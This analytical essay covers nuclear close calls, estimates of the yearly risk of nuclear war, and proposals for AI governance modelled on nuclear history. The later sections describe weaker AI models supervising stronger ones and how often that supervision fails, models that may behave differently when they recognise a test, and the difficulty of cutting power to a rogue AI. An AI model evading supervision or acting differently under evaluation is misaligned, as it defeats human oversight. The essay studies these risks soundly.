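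More evidence appeared in February 2021, when the State Department released a memo by Leonard Perroots, who had been chief of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, reports that a Soviet air force commander ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several aircraft. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Perroots also described a week-long halt in Soviet flying and a 9 November photograph of fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. His commander was inclined to raise the alert level of American forces in response, but Perroots advised him to wait, and the Soviet forces stood down after the exercise.

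Miles had argued the opposite a few months earlier, using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact. East German officers had the exercise scenario beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real intentions. The Czechoslovak military's report on Able Archer was barely a page long. RYaN was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and officials did not agree on its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic matters. Several senior Soviet officers later said that nobody had expected an attack.

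*War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017) is a debate over the evidence between Nate Jones, who edited a book of documents on the Able Archer 83 exercise, and Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence official. They disagree even about the main witness for the view that the Soviets stayed calm, Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters. Rupp reported at the time that NATO was not preparing for war, but said in 2015 that the Soviets had been completely convinced it was. Jones also points to British documents from 1984 that call the Soviet reaction unprecedented. Barrass replies that the Pershing II missiles, which were best suited to a surprise attack, had not yet arrived in West Germany, and that the Soviet General Staff knew this.

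Intercepts and photographs can show that crews loaded bombs, but not whether their commanders expected an attack, were taking precautions or wanted to send NATO a signal. Kaplan's claim that top Soviet leaders thought the exercise was real therefore goes beyond the evidence from Perroots. The Warsaw Pact files are better evidence of what officials believed, but they mostly cover officials in East Berlin and Prague. KGB and Soviet General Staff files are still largely closed, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked.

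The evidence best fits the view that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, though some commanders prepared for one anyway. That would make a deliberate Soviet first strike very unlikely. The remaining danger was that the two sides' forces would keep reacting to each other, and Perroots's advice not to match the Soviet alert helped reduce it. Matching the alert would still have left the two sides a long way from war, but each step would have given the other side more reason to expect an attack.

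Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's main conclusion and treats the story as a warning against using American archives to establish what another government was thinking. But Torigian doubts that Able Archer was much of a test, because the exercise took place every year and the Warsaw Pact knew what to expect. Its calm response is therefore weak evidence of how it would have handled a real shock. Torigian thinks Petrov's alarm may be more revealing, since it was a surprise and the Soviet command still did not believe it. Able Archer may have mattered most through its effect on Ronald Reagan, who came to believe that Soviet leaders truly feared an American attack and softened his policy towards them.

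### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked much like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia and other countries five weeks earlier, but the message apparently never reached the radar crews. Lewis and Pelopidas report that officers worried that a single warhead might explode at high altitude to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

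President Boris Yeltsin learned of the launch within minutes and received the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. He and the chief of the General Staff, who had a second briefcase, talked by telephone as they followed the rocket's path. After several minutes it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia.

This alarm apparently got further than any other, since the final decision was already up to the president. But that last barrier was probably strong, because Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms and the alarm came from a single real rocket whose course radar could track. The incident is better evidence of a failure to pass on a letter than of a narrow escape from war.

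### The same incidents, read in opposite ways

Lewis and Pelopidas examined 13 cases and concluded that the world had been lucky, because individuals had prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and rejected luck as the explanation. He argued that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had almost always been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to disaster.

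They agree surprisingly closely about what happened, since both credit careful people, but they disagree about whether most other officers would have been as careful. The false alarms mostly support Tertrais on this point. American officers in 1979 and 1980 compared the display with the sensors, as the system's designers had intended, and Yeltsin watched the radar track. Perroots gave advice, which was his job. Petrov is the only one who may have broken a rule.

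Lewis and Pelopidas also assess risk differently from Tertrais. They multiply the probability of a nuclear explosion by its consequences, so an incident with a very small chance of war can still count as a serious risk. Tertrais considers how many further steps were needed for war to begin. They would therefore be alarmed by an incident with a one-in-1,000 chance of war, which he would consider distant. Both lists are incomplete, and Lewis and Pelopidas warn that little is known about incidents in China or North Korea.

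### A false report in 2026, and AI in warning systems

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report's writers had used an AI chatbot to produce it. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Stopping the ship could have caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, though nuclear use would still have been many steps away.

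Nobody in this case thought missiles were about to land, so there was more time to check than in the earlier alarms. But the errors of June 1980 were easy to recognise because the numbers looked random, whereas a chatbot can produce a false report that is fluent and plausible. The officers in 1980 could also check the satellite data themselves. Someone who reads an AI summary may have no independent source, and asking a colleague won't help if the colleague relies on the same summary.

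Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task and found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those who knew the most were more balanced, which suggests that training could help. Asking an AI system what to do is riskier than asking it to identify something. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. The models were responding to a simulation in which no real person would die, so the games can't predict what they would recommend in a war, but the results are a reason to be wary of asking them.

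Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not solve the problem of false warnings, because the person in control can still act on false information. RYaN was an early attempt to use computers to judge whether an attack was coming. Its inputs were poor, partly because KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Miles quotes officials who distrusted the whole idea, including one who pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles. Such distrust was a useful safeguard, and it would be harder to maintain with a modern system that is right almost every time.

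AI could also make warning safer, for instance by learning to recognise sunlight on clouds or by finding a notice that nobody had passed on about a research rocket. Recognising an attack is harder because no country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the system on simulated ones. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed data from a simulated attack. A system trained on simulations might well have classified them as genuine unless it also checked the satellites and radars.

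## What the years without nuclear war say about the yearly risk

Historians can argue about each close call separately, but they can also treat the whole period since 1945 as one piece of evidence. By August 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear war. If the risk was the same every year, the chance of such a record is

(1 − yearly risk)^81

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Probability of this risk, if it started at 25% |
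| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 64% |
| 1% | 44% | 31% |
| 3% | 8% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The last column shows how likely each of the four figures is, given the years without nuclear war, for someone who began by thinking them equally likely. Bayes's rule multiplies each figure's starting probability by the chance of no nuclear war over those years at that yearly risk, then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

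The record all but rules out a yearly risk of 10 per cent and counts heavily against 3 per cent. But it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, and it barely distinguishes 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent. Over the next century, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would mean about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent would mean a 63 per cent chance. For the record to favour the lower figure by ten to one, the world would need about 254 years in total without a nuclear war.

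### Starting beliefs and changing risks

Since the evidence is this weak, people who disagreed at the start should still disagree. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that the yearly risk was 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent should still be 81 per cent sure, while someone who began 90 per cent sure of the lower figure should now be 95 per cent sure.

Claiming to have no opinion doesn't solve this. One traditional way to represent ignorance treats every yearly risk from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. After 81 years without nuclear war, that gives a 1.2 per cent chance of one in the next year. But it also implies that in 1945 there was an even chance of nuclear war within a year, which hardly anyone believed. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6 per cent. In an online discussion of the war in Ukraine, two contributors signing as Peter and Josh describe a similar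 problem. A forecaster could list the possible results of a first nuclear explosion as containment on one battlefield, in one region, in Ukraine and so on, and treat them all as equally likely. Large-scale nuclear war would then look improbable only because the list included so many kinds of containment.

The yearly risk has also changed over time. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggests that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than 10 per cent of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, but only 0.13 per cent of the time. Suppose that the crisis carried a 20 per cent risk and each of the other 80 years 0.3 per cent. The chance of no nuclear war would then be 63 per cent, the same as under a steady risk of 0.57 per cent a year. The years without nuclear war are therefore equally likely under both histories, but the steady one implies almost twice as much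 risk in an ordinary year.

A recent rise in the risk would be even harder to detect. If the risk had been 0.1 per cent a year for 80 years and then jumped to 5 per cent for one year, the chance of no nuclear war over the whole period would be 88 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if the risk had never risen.

Hellman wrote in October 2022 that the world had been playing a round of nuclear Russian roulette every fifteen years, and was now playing one for every year of the war in Ukraine. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk rises from about 1.2 to 17 per cent a year. Professional forecasters recruited for Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, almost 50 times lower. Even at 17 per cent a year, there was a 48 per cent chance of getting through the first four years of the war without a nuclear one, so that outcome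 was only about twice as likely at the forecasters' rate.

### What close calls can add

The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one burst a tyre on debris, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Hellman points out that Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and that more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. An engineer could have seen the danger before the crash. Hellman and others have tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war similarly, by following one or more branches of an event tree.

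Hellman's 2008 estimate considered only crises over Cuba. He explains the steps in his course reading for Stanford University.

| Step | Estimate | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something happens that could start a crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10 to 50% | Views of participants in 1962 |
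| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10 to 50% (implied by the result) | Judgement |

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Multiplying the estimates for each step gives a yearly risk of full-scale war between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. Hellman compares this risk to having 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants built around one's home. He considers the estimate too low because nuclear war could also start over Berlin, Taiwan or Kashmir.

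The weakest step in Hellman's estimate is the chance that a crisis turns nuclear. He set aside the low estimates by Bundy and Dillon because Kennedy's advisers knew too little about the Soviet nuclear weapons around Cuba. That is a good reason to distrust the low estimates, but it doesn't make the higher ones accurate. If Bundy's 1 per cent became the lower limit, the bottom of the final range would fall to 0.002 per cent, and the top would be 250 times the bottom. The rate of crises is also uncertain. At 95 per cent confidence, one crisis in 50 years is compatible with any rate from one every nine years to one every 2,000.

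In the later chapter, Hellman argues more simply that a yearly risk of 10 per cent is too high, given the decades without war. He thinks 0.1 per cent is probably too low, because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. At the rate of one crisis like Cuba every 66 years, the world would have about 15 of them in that time, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably lead to nuclear war. He therefore settles on about 1 per cent. His case against 0.1 per cent again depends on how dangerous the 1962 crisis was. If each crisis carried Bundy's 1 per cent risk, the world would have an 86 per cent chance of getting through all 15 without nuclear war.

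Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, assumes that only the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 should count. Adding the 21 years between them to the 36 years without another such incident gives an estimated average of 57 years between incidents. Combined with a guess about how often an incident would lead to war, this gives an 11 per cent chance of nuclear war over 40 years, or about 0.3 per cent a year. Historians who doubt that the 1983 alarm came close to causing a war would reject one of the two data points.

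### Modelling false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a war between the United States and Russia that begins when one of them mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They took the frequency of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983 and added the possibility of mistaking an act of nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other country. In their model, an ordinary alarm in calm times leads to war only if it reaches a missile attack conference and the president orders a launch. In a crisis, a warning from a single type of sensor can also reach the president if nobody can explain it in time.

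Most of the model's inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each of these a range and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. This produced a spread of yearly risks. They also ran the model under two assumptions about calm periods. In the "Danger Calm" version, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In the "Safe Calm" version, they would believe one only during a crisis, so all the risk comes from crises.

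The weakest input is the chance that a president would order a launch. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 give a rate of about 2.7 a year. If one in 100 of these alarms reached the president, and presidents ordered a launch in one in 100 of those cases, the yearly risk from American false alarms would be about 0.03 per cent. If both figures were one in ten, the risk would be 2.7 per cent. No existing records could settle which is closer. The model also treats Russian warning systems as equivalent to American ones, although the Russian records are much poorer. Its estimate of how often crises happen comes partly from Hellman, so any agreement between its results and his is not independent confirmation.

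These problems matter less when analysts use the model to compare two policies. Halving the number of false alarms roughly halves the risk from them, whatever the chance that a president would launch.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every route to nuclear war. They described 14 scenarios, divided between intentional first strikes and strikes by a state that wrongly believes it is retaliating, and matched them to 60 historical incidents. They declined to calculate a probability because they would have needed to know how close each incident came to war, and they cite Lewis and Pelopidas's disagreement with Tertrais on that question.

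A list of incidents adds almost nothing to an estimate of the yearly risk without evidence about how many barriers held in each incident and how strong they were. If about 60 incidents passed without a war, then at 95 per cent confidence the average risk per incident was below about 5 per cent. Multiplying this by the number of incidents per year gives a yearly risk below about 4 per cent, which is almost the same limit that the years without war give on their own.

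### What experts and forecasters think

The largest survey of expert opinion is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They surveyed specialists in nuclear policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

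| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1 to 18.5% | about 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15 to 2.3% | about 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1 to 35% | about 0.5% |

The past can't show which group is right, because 81 years without such a war would have been likely at either group's yearly rate. The chance would have been about 82 per cent at the experts' rate and about 96 per cent at the superforecasters'. The superforecasters have better forecasting records, but as Williams and colleagues note, most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. The experts know more about the subject, but some may have chosen it because they were already worried.

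The experts and superforecasters disagreed partly about how likely the great powers are to fight. Both groups thought that a conflict between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. The median expert gave such a conflict a 5 per cent chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 1.8 per cent. Participants also disagreed about how an accidental nuclear explosion would affect the risk. About 15 per cent said it would lower their estimate, because it might frighten governments into taking more care.

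Earlier surveys produced yearly risks from about 0.05 to 2.2 per cent, partly because they asked about different events. The highest came from 79 specialists in 2005, whose median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No such attack happened, but their estimate implied an 80 per cent chance that none would. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a pilot study that compared specialists with skilled forecasters on nuclear use and the escalation that might follow. It aimed partly to find out why they disagree, which could be more useful than another median estimate.

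### Whether survivors see a biased record

All of these calculations treat the years without nuclear war as evidence. But if a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to study the record. The resulting bias is called observation selection.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the bias could be, mainly for natural disasters. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Over a million years, each has an even chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and nine eruptions in ten kill all intelligent life. About 500 planets have no eruption and 50 survive one. Only 50 of the 550 planets with anyone left to look, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, so the true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors see. In symbols, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the apparent one by a factor of

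(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly wipe out humanity. Their term for the histories that nobody could observe is the "anthropic shadow". If every nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone alive in 2026 would look back on 81 years without one, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1 or 10 per cent.

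*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy student, uses a similar idea to challenge the credit that deterrence and treaties receive. Some theologians argue that the laws of physics are so well suited to life that somebody must have designed them. A common reply is that many universes with different laws may exist, and living things will find themselves in one that permits life. The essay supposes that many worlds with nuclear weapons exist too. Some would avoid nuclear war by luck alone, and most people would live in those, because a war leaves fewer people. Living in a peaceful world would then be poor evidence that anyone had designed the peace well.

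The essay treats four incidents, including Goldsboro and the Norwegian rocket, as coin tosses, which gives a 6 per cent chance of surviving them all. Allowing for other dangers, it assumes that 95 per cent of worlds had a global nuclear catastrophe before 2020 and that each catastrophe reduced the population by 95 per cent. By its formula, the share of people who live after a catastrophe is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

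The other 51 per cent of people would live in the 5 per cent of worlds that escaped.

A 50 percent chance of war is far too high for most of these incidents. An explosion at Goldsboro, for example, would not automatically have started a war. The essay also assumes that many worlds exist, which it admits is controversial. Even if they do, that doesn't make this one any more likely to survive. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related mistake, the inverse gambler's fallacy, in which someone walks into a room, sees a double six and concludes that there must have been many earlier rolls.

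Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects more generally that long survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 with a risk of 3 per cent, and that any nuclear war kills everyone. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer worlds and 85 of the more dangerous ones still have people. All the survivors see no nuclear war in their past, and 92 per cent of the surviving worlds are the safer kind. The survivors therefore have good reason to think their own world is safer, and this evidence is exactly as strong as Bayes's rule gave at the start.

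Thomas says the figure of 5.5 is misleading for the same reason. Suppose the geological record covers 22 periods and shows two eruptions, a rate of one in 11. If the true chance per period were one in two, survivors would still expect to see about that rate, but there would very probably have been no survivors. A history with two harmless eruptions and no fatal one is about 5,000 times more likely if the true chance is one in 11 than if it is one in two. Ćirković and colleagues considered what survivors would see but left out how unlikely survival would be.

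Survival is not always evidence of safety. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found such people anyway. If the researcher had picked the ten when they were young, their survival would be good evidence. To show that humanity is more like the second group, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies Earth's history. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, so their survival is clearly evidence for her that the risk was low. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of the risk.

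This reply depends on where reasoning should start, which is disputed. Some philosophers start with an imagined person who knows that they exist but not who they are, and who matches their beliefs to the known chances at that point. Learning who they are then favours histories with fewer people, including those that a catastrophe cut short, so the two effects no longer cancel. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such a strange starting point. That seems right, since otherwise the evidence from a series of coin tosses could depend on how many people would be born as a result.

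The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for supervolcanoes, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, classes nuclear war as a global catastrophe but not a threat to humanity's existence. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent and humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a war, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives a bias of only about 5 per cent. A war that killed 10 million people, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, would leave more than 99.8 per cent of the world's population alive.

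Observation selection also can't hide smaller uses of nuclear weapons. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 3 per cent, with half of such wars staying limited and the other half killing everyone. Survivors could not have observed a fatal war, but they would have about a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one limited nuclear war in their past, and there has been none in ours.

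## Plans for AI that rest on a reading of nuclear history

Several groups have proposed a designed exit from the dangers of advanced AI, meaning a plan made in advance to end a period of acute danger from a technology. The best-known plans each copy something from the nuclear age and depend on the belief that it helped prevent a nuclear war.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics say the two technologies are too different, since AI is fast-changing software, built by private companies, with uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can help without a close match, because nuclear history supplies developed theories of deterrence and examples of what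 failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

That is a fair defence, but Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the sample is skewed towards people who find the comparison useful. The review discusses at length whether nuclear measures would suit AI, but hardly addresses whether those measures prevented a nuclear war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A superintelligence would be an AI system vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build one alone. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, and either would threaten other countries' survival. Those countries could sabotage the project, because training the best models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. A government that expects sabotage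 has less reason to start such a project. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, a standoff between two countries that could each destroy the other in retaliation.

The sabotage would escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, then threats to other targets. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. To make the standoff more stable, governments would accept inspections and say in advance what actions they would respond to. They would also avoid protecting their data centres too well, much as the ABM Treaty kept the superpowers exposed to each other's missiles.

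In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM means pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

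Iran is a closer precedent than the Cold War for strikes on a rival's data centres, but not an encouraging one. The raid on Fordow did not prevent a war in 2026 or Iranian talk of leaving the NPT. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had the bomb, and in 1969 Moscow held back from striking China even though China had few nuclear weapons. A Chinese or American leader thinking of striking the other's data centres would face a much larger arsenal than China had then.

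Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The more one credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace, the harder it is to believe that anyone would carry out the higher steps of MAIM's escalation ladder.

### Whether the threat would be enough

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model to explain why AI rivals might race without such a threat. The model's rule for a nuclear first strike is much like the one in the earlier province example: the more damage retaliation would do, the lower the chance of retaliation an attacker can accept.

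In the model's AI race, a country that stops doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival carries on. Each country faces the same damage whether it races or stops, so neither stops, however terrible the disaster would be. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will carry on regardless. MAIM is meant to add the missing penalty for racing.

The threat of sabotage may be too small a penalty to deter a country from pursuing an AI project. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it, because developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND add that a country that stops voluntarily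 is certain to lose its programme, while one that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. It would push the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival refused all inspections, others would learn how hostile its intentions were. These are real benefits, but they would slow a race rather than deter one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

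### What a rival could see, and when

An intelligence recursion, unlike a missile launch, has no obvious starting date. Companies already use AI for a growing share of their own research, and no single increase looks like a reason for war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have been vague about which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether any country wanted to take it down.

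In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could judge a rival's progress toward superintelligence. Satellites can see data centres but not better algorithms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing infrastructure. A government might also mistake a stockpile of chips for an attempt to build superintelligence when the owner only wanted to expand a cloud service.

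Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 large projects, one of which is a recursion. If it has a 90 per cent chance of spotting the recursion and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, only about 15 per cent of its warnings will be right. The agency would at least have longer to check a warning than the officers at NORAD did. Hendrycks and Khoja say in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis notes that others think it could be too fast to identify and respond to.

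The time available to respond matters more than almost anything else here. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models it as a response window, equal to the catch-up time minus the delay in implementing a response. The same idea applies to sabotage. If a project needs six months to reach a decisive lead, and a rival needs three months to notice and two to act, the rival has a month to spare. If faster research cuts the six months to four, the rival acts a month too late.

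### Copying the second strike instead

Other researchers at RAND want to copy what they think stabilised the Cold War. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading country could signal restraint so that rivals have less reason to attack it.

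These plans conflict with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. The choice between them depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than others, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. If so, a rival would have no good moment to strike and little need to. But if a few months of automated research could produce an overwhelming lead, nobody could stop a country with well-protected data centres from gaining it.

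Both camps credit deterrence with the nuclear peace. Mazarr argues that the peace really came from guaranteed retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured destruction has helped to prevent nuclear war. If Mueller is right that the superpowers had no wish to fight anyway, the nuclear peace is weak evidence that deterrence would work for AI, because companies and governments do want to be first. If luck kept some false alarms from leading to war, a system in which governments act on uncertain warnings is a poor model for AI.

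### Locks that a model could carry

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps people without the code from arming a warhead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared such safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and drew lessons for AI. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that more complex technology takes more trust and joint technical work to share. The idea of a coded lock was easy to pass on, and a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech in 1962, but helping another country fit locks to its warheads would mean learning how those warheads work.

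AI safety methods probably differ in the same way. A company can publish a training technique without much risk, but checking a rival's safeguards may require access to the model itself. Ding therefore treats the feasibility of "permissive action links for AI" as dependent on trust between the countries involved.

One version would put the lock on the chips, so that they could not run a very large training job without a coded authorisation. The nuclear lock works because it sits deep inside the warhead, and nobody can copy a warhead by stealing a file. A trained model is a file, so anyone who steals it can run it on chips without locks. To prevent this, nearly all the world's powerful chips would need locks.

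Even a perfect chip lock, like a permissive action link, would stop only people without authorisation. It would not prevent a company with permission to train a model from losing control of it. Operators also want their systems available at all times, which gives them a reason to leave a lock open, as Blair said the Strategic Air Command did with Minuteman missiles.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI fast enough. If the company refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. They would also have to find the hardware, and backup generators might keep it running, as on-site power kept data centres running in two recent grid failures.

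### Calculating the risk beforehand

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had been above three in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT want AI companies to make a similar calculation before building a superintelligence. They call the chance of losing control of it the "Compton constant".

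Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), studies one way to keep control, in which a weaker AI system that people trust supervises a stronger one. They treat supervision as a contest and give each side an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. With equal ratings each side wins half the time. If the supervisor is rated lower by some gap, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

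A gap of 400 points gives the supervisor a 9 per cent chance. It may do better if supervising is easier than cheating, or if people use a chain of systems, each supervising a slightly stronger one. Suppose supervising is worth an extra 400 points, and the strongest system is 400 points above the one people trust. A single step then succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points each, the chance that all succeed falls to 52 per cent, because more steps can fail.

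Tegmark and the students tested existing language models in four games. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three (a hidden-role game, a game about sabotaged code and a war game). Tegmark has put the Compton constant for a race to superintelligence above 90 per cent.

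The games support the modest claim that supervising a much stronger system is unreliable with the methods tested. They can't support a figure for the whole world, because that also depends on what else people do to keep control and on what the system would try to do. The atmosphere calculation was much easier. Physicists found that hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than nuclear reactions in it would release.

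Even good physicists can get such a calculation wrong. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

The strong links that help prevent accidental detonation in a modern warhead are a better comparison for AI than the question of whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, because warhead engineers also had to argue that a risk was tiny when they could not test it directly.

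| | Warhead | Trained AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has to be prevented | Electricity reaching the detonators by accident | Any course of action that escapes human control |
| How engineers test it | They burn, crush and shock the parts | They set tasks and watch what the model does |
| Effect of testing on behaviour | None | The model may recognise a test and act differently |
| Changes after testing | Parts age slowly | New tools and further training can add abilities |
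| Whether safeguards fail independently | Often, if their mechanisms differ | Doubtful if similar models supervise each other |

The one-in-a-million argument for warheads depends on a few well-understood parts, and nobody has identified comparable parts in a language model. Abecassis notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities.

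A calculation could still help compare two ways of supervising an AI model, just as models of false alarms are better at comparing policies than at estimating the risk of war. Companies would also have to state their assumptions. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose a rule from nuclear power regulation, under which the developer must show that the risk is below a set limit. If no developer can show that, the rule amounts to a ban, which Tegmark would probably want.

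### An international agency for AI

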